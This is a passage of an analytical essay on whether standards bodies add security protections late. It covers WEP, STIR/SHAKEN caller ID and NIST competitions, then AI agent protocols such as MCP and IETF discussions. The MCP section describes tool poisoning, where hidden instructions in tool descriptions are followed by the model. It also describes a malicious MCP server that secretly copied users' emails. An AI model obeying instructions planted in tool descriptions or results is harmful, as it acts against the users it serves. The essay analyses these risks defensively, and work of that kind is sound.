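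American export rules were one reason for WEP's original 40-bit keys, but longer keys would not have stopped its initialization vectors from repeating. Jesse Walker of Intel pointed this out to the IEEE in October 2000, three years after the vote. A ballot shows whether the industry accepts a standard, and 75% support does not show that anyone competent has tried to break it. If a cryptographer had taken part and raised an objection that went unanswered, that should have been enough to stop WEP under Resnick's account of rough consensus.

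The IEEE finished a full replacement for WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption, in 2004. By then the Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade group that owns the Wi-Fi name, was already certifying an interim repair that could run on much of the existing equipment. From March 2006 it required the full replacement in every new device it certified. The group could impose this protection without any law because manufacturers wanted its logo on the box, but the IETF has no logo to withhold.

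### Signed caller ID and the law

The clearest test of a legal mandate is caller ID in the United States. A caller's phone company supplies the number that appears on the recipient's screen, so a dishonest caller can often display somebody else's. The IETF designed a way to sign the number, called STIR. It allowed many variations, so two industry groups, ATIS and the SIP Forum, wrote a common version called SHAKEN. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN on their Internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, as the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) recounts. (The FCC is the US telecommunications regulator.)

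A signed call works like this:

1. The caller's company writes a short statement containing the caller's number and a grade for how much it knows about the caller, and signs it.
2. It puts the statement in the message that sets up the call, along with the address of the certificate needed to check the signature.
3. Any companies in between pass the statement on.
4. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use the grade when it decides whether to block the call or label it as spam.

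An A means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that link. C usually means the call came from somewhere else, such as a foreign network.

The mandate has led to a lot of call signing, mostly by large companies. TNS (2026), which analyses calls for carriers, compared traffic between the seven largest carriers with traffic between smaller ones. TransNexus, which sells signing software, counts calls that are still signed when they reach its customers.

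| What the company measured | Share signed | Date |
|---|---:|---|
| Traffic between the seven largest carriers (TNS) | 85% | 2025 |
| Traffic between smaller carriers (TNS) | 17.5% | 2025 |
| Calls arriving at TransNexus customers | 38.0% | September 2025 |
| Calls arriving at TransNexus customers | 54.8% | August 2026 |

The last two figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The 11-month gain between them overstates the longer trend because the first was an 18-month low and the second a record high. Smaller carriers had reached only about 20% by mid-2026, according to TNS (2026).

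### Where signatures disappear

STIR/SHAKEN doesn't work on older telephone networks, including those that use SS7. A call that crosses one loses its signature, even if every other company on the route supports STIR/SHAKEN. The same problem hurt BGPsec. If 80% of networks can carry signatures and a call crosses three networks chosen at random, the signature survives 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports that companies were signing nearly 70% of outgoing Internet calls, but only 15–24% of calls arrived with a valid signature.

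Congress let companies with older networks wait until a suitable method was "reasonably available". Until then, FCC rules let a company comply without upgrading by taking part in the industry's efforts to develop such a method. This gave companies that disliked the expense little reason to finish quickly. The industry did propose sending the signed statement separately over the Internet, as *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes. In April 2025, nearly four years after the deadline, the FCC began a formal process to decide whether these methods were good enough to require.

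Calls from abroad are another gap, because the American company that receives them usually can't verify the caller. According to research cited in Nassar's *Robocalls* (2026), STIR/SHAKEN failed to reduce the number of robocalls because robocallers adapted to exploit foreign calls and old circuits. Robocalls reached a record 5.5 billion in October 2022, more than a year after the deadline, though there might have been even more without the mandate.

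### A signature on a false statement

A valid signature proves which company graded the call, but the grade may be wrong. The caller pays that company, while a fraudulent call harms the recipient. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given A grades to 3,978 robocalls with forged numbers and a fake recording of President Biden's voice. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) also cites a bankers' association that examined 12,900 calls forging the numbers of 47 large companies and found that more than half had an A or a B.

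The grades still contain some information. In TransNexus's August figures, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But A is by far the most common grade, so a phone company that let through every call with an A would have let through about 39% of the robocalls that had a grade.

Companies can lose the right to sign calls, but this rarely happens. After the FCC removed many providers from a database of companies allowed to pass on calls, the authority that oversees signing checked whether to expel them too. STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) says the check found 52 candidates and led to only a few removals. One difficulty is that a provider can let one registration lapse while keeping another under an affiliate's name.

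In May 2026 the FCC proposed writing the grades into its rules, specifying what evidence each one needs, and making it easier to cut off offenders. In the proposal, the FCC first gives vague standards as the primary cause of wrong grades, then about a page later calls dishonest companies the main driver. Clearer rules would help honest companies that are confused, but dishonest ones already know their grades are false.

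The law also made the standard harder to update. The FCC requires each company to follow at least the version in force at its own deadline, which for the first companies is the March 2020 version. It is now asking whether to require the current version. ATIS, discussing methods for older networks, told the FCC that "standards are not a proxy for regulations". Vendors can choose whether to adopt a working group's correction until a regulator requires it, which takes another round of public comment.

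### NIST's competitions

The US standards agency, NIST, has chosen some of the world's most widely used cryptography through open competitions. In 1997 it asked for a cipher to replace one whose keys had become too short. Entrants had to publish their designs and supply working reference code. NIST made security the most important criterion, and cryptographers around the world spent about two years attacking the 15 candidates. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, now called AES, which the replacement for WEP uses.

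A similar NIST process to find cryptography that resists quantum computers led to ML-KEM. One candidate, SIKE, had been under public review for more than four years when two researchers broke it in July 2022, in about an hour on one processor core. This was a success for the process because they broke SIKE before NIST had standardised it.

Running code helped security here because anyone could test the reference code for speed and mistakes. A candidate also couldn't win just because people were already using it. If the IETF's culture does disadvantage safety mechanisms, the cause is more likely its respect for software already in use than its demand for software that works.

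In 2006 NIST published a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, without putting it through an open competition. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could know a secret that made its output predictable. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after the Snowden documents suggested that the NSA had planted this weakness. ISO had also standardised the generator, so a formal international vote did not keep it from becoming a standard.

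However, competitions work best for a well-defined component that outsiders can attack. They would have been little help with third-party cookies, where everyone understood the problem but the companies disagreed about whose interests should come first. Getting people to use a new cipher is also comparatively easy, because it usually fits into a protocol they already run and government purchasing rules encourage vendors to include it.

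### What so few cases can settle

SS7 and WEP disprove the strongest version of the complaint, that only a culture like the IETF's neglects protections, but they don't prove that formal bodies are equally bad. If formal committees neglected security in one standard out of ten and the IETF in five out of ten, someone looking for famous failures would still find SS7 and WEP. A fair comparison would take a random sample of standards from each body and record which protections were in the first version and how long people took to use those protections.

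The ITU also published SS7 in 1980, while the IETF published Diameter in 2003, after years of worms and break-ins. Diameter's stricter rules may owe as much to those years as to the IETF. The time gap matters less for what happened after publication, because operators were running both protocols at the same time and neglected security in both. The evidence for incentives is therefore stronger than the evidence for or against any decision rule.

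A mandate can change those incentives, as the STIR/SHAKEN mandate did for large carriers and the US government's HTTPS rule did for federal websites. But it is much easier to require something an inspector can see. A regulator can count signatures, just as the RFC Editor can check that a document has a security section. Checking whether a phone company knows its customers takes an investigation, and a company that profits from not knowing has an incentive to slow it down.

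## AI agent protocols: whether the pattern is repeating

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as booking a flight or editing a file. The main protocols for these agents are at most about two years old, so their designers may still be able to add protections before that becomes as hard as it was for DNS or BGP. A single company, Anthropic, released the most widely used one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and needed neither rough consensus nor a ballot to do so. If protections have been delayed in MCP too, rough consensus can't fully explain such delays.

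### What happens in one tool call

A language model produces only text, so the application around it has to run any tools the model uses. Before MCP, developers often wrote separate code for each combination of application and tool. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 pieces of code. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs one piece, or 110 in all.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a report to a colleague. The user has already connected the assistant to an MCP server, a small program that offers tools, in this case for email.

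1. The assistant's application asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as an address and a message.
2. The application adds these descriptions to the text that the model reads, along with the user's request.
3. The model picks the email tool and writes out the inputs.
4. The application may ask the user to approve the action. It then sends the inputs to the server.
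5. The server sends the email and returns a result, which the application adds to the model's text.

The model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' results as one body of text. A dishonest tool maker can hide an instruction in a tool's description, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. Engineers call this tool poisoning. An ordinary interoperability test would not detect it, because every message has the right format.

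Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI began supporting it across its products the following March. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, and note that the Internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. The comparison exaggerates MCP's adoption, since publishing a small server is far easier than connecting a university computer was in the 1980s, and some of the 70,000 may have no users. Even so, a change that breaks existing servers would now affect a lot of people.

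### Authorisation as an option

MCP added a standard but optional way to control access to restricted servers in March 2025, four months after its release. The method uses OAuth, an existing IETF system that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

Under OAuth, a service has to identify the program asking for access. A developer usually registers the program with the service in advance, which is manageable for a few large services. But if 1,000 applications might each connect to any of 1,000 MCP servers, developers could need a million registrations. MCP therefore relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a program register itself when it first connects.

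This moved the work to the people running MCP servers, who often didn't know how to do it safely. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, tested remote servers that had authorisation and found a registration flaw in 96.6% of them. Some of these flaws would let an attacker intercept the code that a program exchanges for access to a user's account.

The 96.6% covers only MCP servers with authorisation, and it doesn't show how many attackers had used the flaws. It suggests that making authorisation compulsory would have achieved little by itself. Almost everybody who implemented it made a mistake, so a requirement might mainly have produced more servers with the same mistakes. IPsec in IPv6 had a similar problem with keys.

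In November 2025 MCP moved to a simpler method, in which a program publishes a description of itself at a web address and uses that address as its name. The server looks up the description when it needs it, so it no longer has to accept and store a registration from every program that connects. MCP kept the old method as a fallback for software that hasn't changed, so the flaws can persist wherever servers still accept it.

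MCP's replacement text came eight months after the original, whereas DNSSEC's took eight years. We can't infer from this how quickly server operators have adopted MCP's correction.

### Scanning for later

Users also need to know whether a server can be trusted. MCP's official registry, a public list of available servers, opened as a preview in September 2025. The community can report bad entries, but the registry's designers left source-code scanning and defences against tool poisoning for later versions.

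An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked properly for 15 versions, then an update began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. A scan of the first version would have found nothing wrong, so a registry would have to scan every update to catch a change like this. Asking the user for approval wouldn't have helped either, because the request would have looked like a request to send any other email.

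The MCP specification relies heavily on user approval. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the edition of 28 July 2026 requires users to "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". An application can prompt users for consent, but neither it nor the protocol can ensure that they understand what they are approving. Bucknall and colleagues object that this approach leaves application developers and users responsible for safety.

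### Whose job it is to start a server safely

Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer. To start one, the application reads a command from its settings and runs it. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can change the settings can run any program on the computer. Software built with the kits behaves the same way.

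One proposed remedy was for applications to start only verified servers, each with a published manifest file that describes the server and how to start it. Anthropic answered that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in MCP. MCP relies on the settings being trustworthy, and the application's developer must ensure they are. An update to MCP's security policy later stated this explicitly.

Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a programmer who types the command on their own machine, since anyone else who can edit those settings can probably do a lot of damage anyway. It is weaker for an application that takes settings from a web form or a shared project, because a stranger might be able to supply the command. A check in the shared kits would have to be written correctly only once, but without it every developer has to notice this difference. If 100 developers each have a 95% chance of handling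 it correctly, about five of their applications will be unsafe.

However, the remedy would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a manifest and applications were updated to check it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that coordinating such a change gets harder as the number of servers grows. MCP was only 17 months old at the time, so this is the best sign in its history that protections are already becoming hard to add. It doesn't prove that this difficulty decided the matter, because Anthropic's stated reason was about responsibility. A manifest also wouldn't have been a complete solution, since the malicious email server could have had one.

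### What the comparison with the Internet establishes

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP could repeat the Internet's history, in which protections were added late and with difficulty, because it has the same network effects and becomes more useful as more people adopt it. They conclude that retrofitting agent protocols could be at least as hard as retrofitting the Internet.

They write that they "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP" and claim only that the conditions for one are present. The flaws they describe are serious, but new software often has serious flaws. To show a growing deficit, researchers would have to test the same sort of sample repeatedly, for example by measuring each year how many heavily used servers still accept the old registration method.

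The lower bound is less convincing than the rest of the argument. Network effects keep people on MCP, but not necessarily on its weakest options. A server can adopt the new registration method as soon as its users' applications support it, without waiting for other servers. This is more like a website adopting HTTPS than a network adopting BGPsec. The official kits could also spread a repair to many developers at once, just as they spread the flaw. However, the Internet's engineers knew how to encrypt and sign messages, whereas nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore a malicious instruction.

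Bucknall and colleagues raise this last problem themselves. They compare attacks on agents with phishing, which exploits a person rather than the email protocol. People's susceptibility to scams changes slowly, but companies update models every few months. An update can remove a weakness without any change to the protocol, or introduce one that the protocol's designers didn't expect. Authentication and authorisation remain necessary, but an authenticated server can still send the model a harmful instruction.

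The paper suggests three measures based on what helped HTTPS spread: free, automatic scanning and certification of servers; software development kits that warn users about uncertified servers by default; and large customers or governments that require certificates for critical servers. These could work for known faults in code, but they first need a definition of a safe server, and the specification doesn't yet contain one for many important protections.

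### Who can change MCP

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI, Google and others. MCP's maintainers kept day-to-day technical control. Two lead maintainers hold their positions for life and have the final say, and six core maintainers work under them. In October 2026 all of these maintainers worked for the foundation's eight "platinum" members, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

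Each platinum member has a seat on the foundation's governing board and another on its technical committee. The next tier of members shares one seat on the board, and the lower tiers have none. The charter allows at most eight platinum members. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the original projects, can each veto changes to the charter.

The IETF fills many of its leadership positions through a committee of ten randomly chosen volunteers, and participants can petition to have a leader removed. MCP's wider community has no such power over the lead maintainers. PyTorch, another Linux Foundation project led by one person, at least lets a large majority of its core maintainers remove that person.

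Concentrated control could help a protection or block it. Supporters of compulsory encryption in HTTP/2 had to persuade many objectors, whereas two people in control can adopt a safer default if they want one. But if the same two people think a protection is someone else's responsibility, the people at risk have no one to appeal to. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this tension and don't accuse anyone of abusing the arrangement.

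### NIST's voluntary approach

NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a summit session in India that month, where the acting director of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation described the plans. NIST had asked companies what security problems they faced with agents and drafted guidance on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. It also planned to meet with people in education, health care and finance to find out what was keeping them from using agents. A hospital, for instance, might hold off because it can't tell how agents handle patients' personal information.

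The resulting standards would be voluntary. The acting director gave the example of brake lights, which he said are red because the industry agreed on it with NIST's help, not because of a mandate. (US safety rules do require red brake lights now, however the practice began.)

Companies that sell agents have their own reasons to want some protections. Anthropic's representative on the panel said that customers need security and authentication before they trust an agent with financial data. Google DeepMind's representative recalled that people thought it was insane to put a credit card number online until HTTPS came along. Payments are also where web encryption first took hold. If the economic argument is right, agents will likewise be safest where the company using them loses money when something goes wrong, and people who never chose to use an agent, such as those whose messages it reads,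 will get less protection. A voluntary standard would make it easier for careful companies to protect those people, but would give careless companies little reason to do so.

### The IETF considers a working group

IETF participants started discussing agents as MCP was spreading. A side meeting in Montreal in late 2025 drew 125 people in person and about as many online, according to the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes a second meeting, in March 2026, to sort out the overlapping proposals. On 23 July, participants at the IETF's Vienna meeting considered whether to form a working group called Agent Communication Protocols, or agentproto.

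The proposed charter, reproduced in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), had two main parts. The first was a protocol for long conversations between agents, or between agents and tools, that could mix text, voice and video and recover from a lost connection. The second was a framework showing how the new protocol would fit with others. MCP and Agent2Agent, its counterpart for communication between agents, could both run on top of the new protocol.

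The IETF (2026) minutes of the meeting give the results of eight shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
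| Should the IETF form a group based on this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

(One of the chairs compiled these draft minutes with an AI tool and asked readers to check the names against the recording.)

These were not votes, and only a small part of the meeting answered. APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) puts total attendance at 1,902, including remote participants, and no question drew more than 210 answers. The answers on scope and on forming a group are also less contradictory than they look, because someone could want a group based on the draft charter and still want to rewrite the charter first, as several speakers did.

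Forty-two people offered to write software and more than three times as many offered to write or review documents, which is somewhat at odds with the IETF's belief in running code. But the chairs added the question about software during the session, and only 110 people answered it. Forty-two would be plenty if they included the right people, since even the routing security group asks for only two implementations. The organisers left blank the space for open-source projects implementing the work in the first version of their meeting request, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*. In a later version, they wrote that they had been working closely with such projects and wanted to design parts that those projects could adopt.

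It is unclear how much the existing projects want from the IETF. Santosh Pallagatti asked why MCP and Agent2Agent, which already handle long exchanges on a large scale, would rebuild on an IETF protocol. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next edition of MCP would remove sessions, the records that link one message to the next, just as the IETF was proposing to add a layer for them. However, someone from MCP had suggested changes to the charter, which the organisers took as willingness to cooperate.

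### What the charter left out

The proposed charter excluded "AI agent behavioral security" and gave preventing hallucinations as an example. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding the whole subject. She wanted a protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls, though she didn't expect it to solve deepfakes.

The disagreement is over which protections the protocol should supply in case the models fail, which is narrower than the charter's heading suggests. Nobody at the meeting seems to have asked the IETF to repair the models. The charter allowed work on limiting the harm from a model's mistakes by having the protocol ask the user to confirm an action. Two of the organisers, Rosenberg and Jennings (2026), go further in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*. They call such mistakes unavoidable and want the protocols "designed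 to manage the harms".

The charter also sent identity and authorisation to other IETF groups. This avoids duplicate work and gives the questions to specialists, but the new protocol could be ready before its protections are. Kathleen Moriarty noted in the meeting's chat that OAuth had not fit and that people were already proposing alternatives. If the session protocol came out first, companies adopting it would have to improvise those protections.

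After the meeting, the chairs took the charter back to the mailing list for revision. The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The agenda for a session on forming an auditing group listed agentproto and OAuth as related work. This suggests that people were still pursuing the idea, but it doesn't show that the IETF had approved a working group. Auditing would provide some of what Bisht asked for, since a reliable record of an agent's actions can help uncover misuse, though only after it has happened.

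### Running code for an unsolved problem

At the July meeting, Stephen Farrell said that agents would have to pass very complicated authorisation information to each other, and that nobody had a proof of concept showing they could do this safely. He suggested dropping the framework, letting others build something that worked, and then deciding which gaps the IETF should fill.

A simple case shows the difficulty. A user lets a travel agent spend up to $500. The travel agent passes part of the job to a second agent, and so on through a chain of five. If all five hold the user's full authority, and each has an independent 2% chance of being fooled by an attacker, the chance that at least one agent with access to the money is fooled is

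1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If only the agent that pays can spend the money, the risk falls to 2%. But then each agent has to work out how much authority the next one needs, often before anyone knows how the task will go. Justin Richer made the related point at the meeting that no part of the system should hold all the rights when it needs only some.

Farrell asked for running code for the sake of safety, as the routing security group does. His proposal would keep the IETF from endorsing a design that nobody can operate safely. It wouldn't stop companies from connecting agents in the meantime, which they already do with MCP. Cullen Jennings drew the opposite conclusion from similar doubts. He thought some uses might be impossible to secure reasonably today, but that the IETF should do the work because it is rigorous about security and privacy.

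It's also unclear what would count as a proof of concept. Software that checks signatures should reject a forged message every time, but a model that resists malicious instructions may do so only most of the time. If it resists 300 randomly chosen attacks in a row, testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing the test (0.99³⁰⁰). But real attackers look for attacks that work and repeat them, rather than choosing at random. The result also applies only to the version of the model tested.

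Running code is more informative about protections that still work when the model has been fooled. A payment service can refuse to spend more than $500 whatever the agent asks for, and testers can check this with ordinary software. They can also cancel an agent's permission halfway through a task and see whether every other agent in the chain loses access. Pamela Dingle warned at the meeting that cancelling permission is much harder than starting a session, especially if the agent is no longer available. A trial could also test a requirement raised by Naveed Ihsanullah, that an investigator can still find out who was responsible for an agent after its credentials have expired.

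User confirmation needs a different kind of trial, because it depends on the person as well as the software. The IETF's January article raised the question of whether a standard for confirmation would cause "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about every 200 days. Two programs could exchange all these requests correctly and still fail to protect the user. A useful trial would include a few harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many people approved them.
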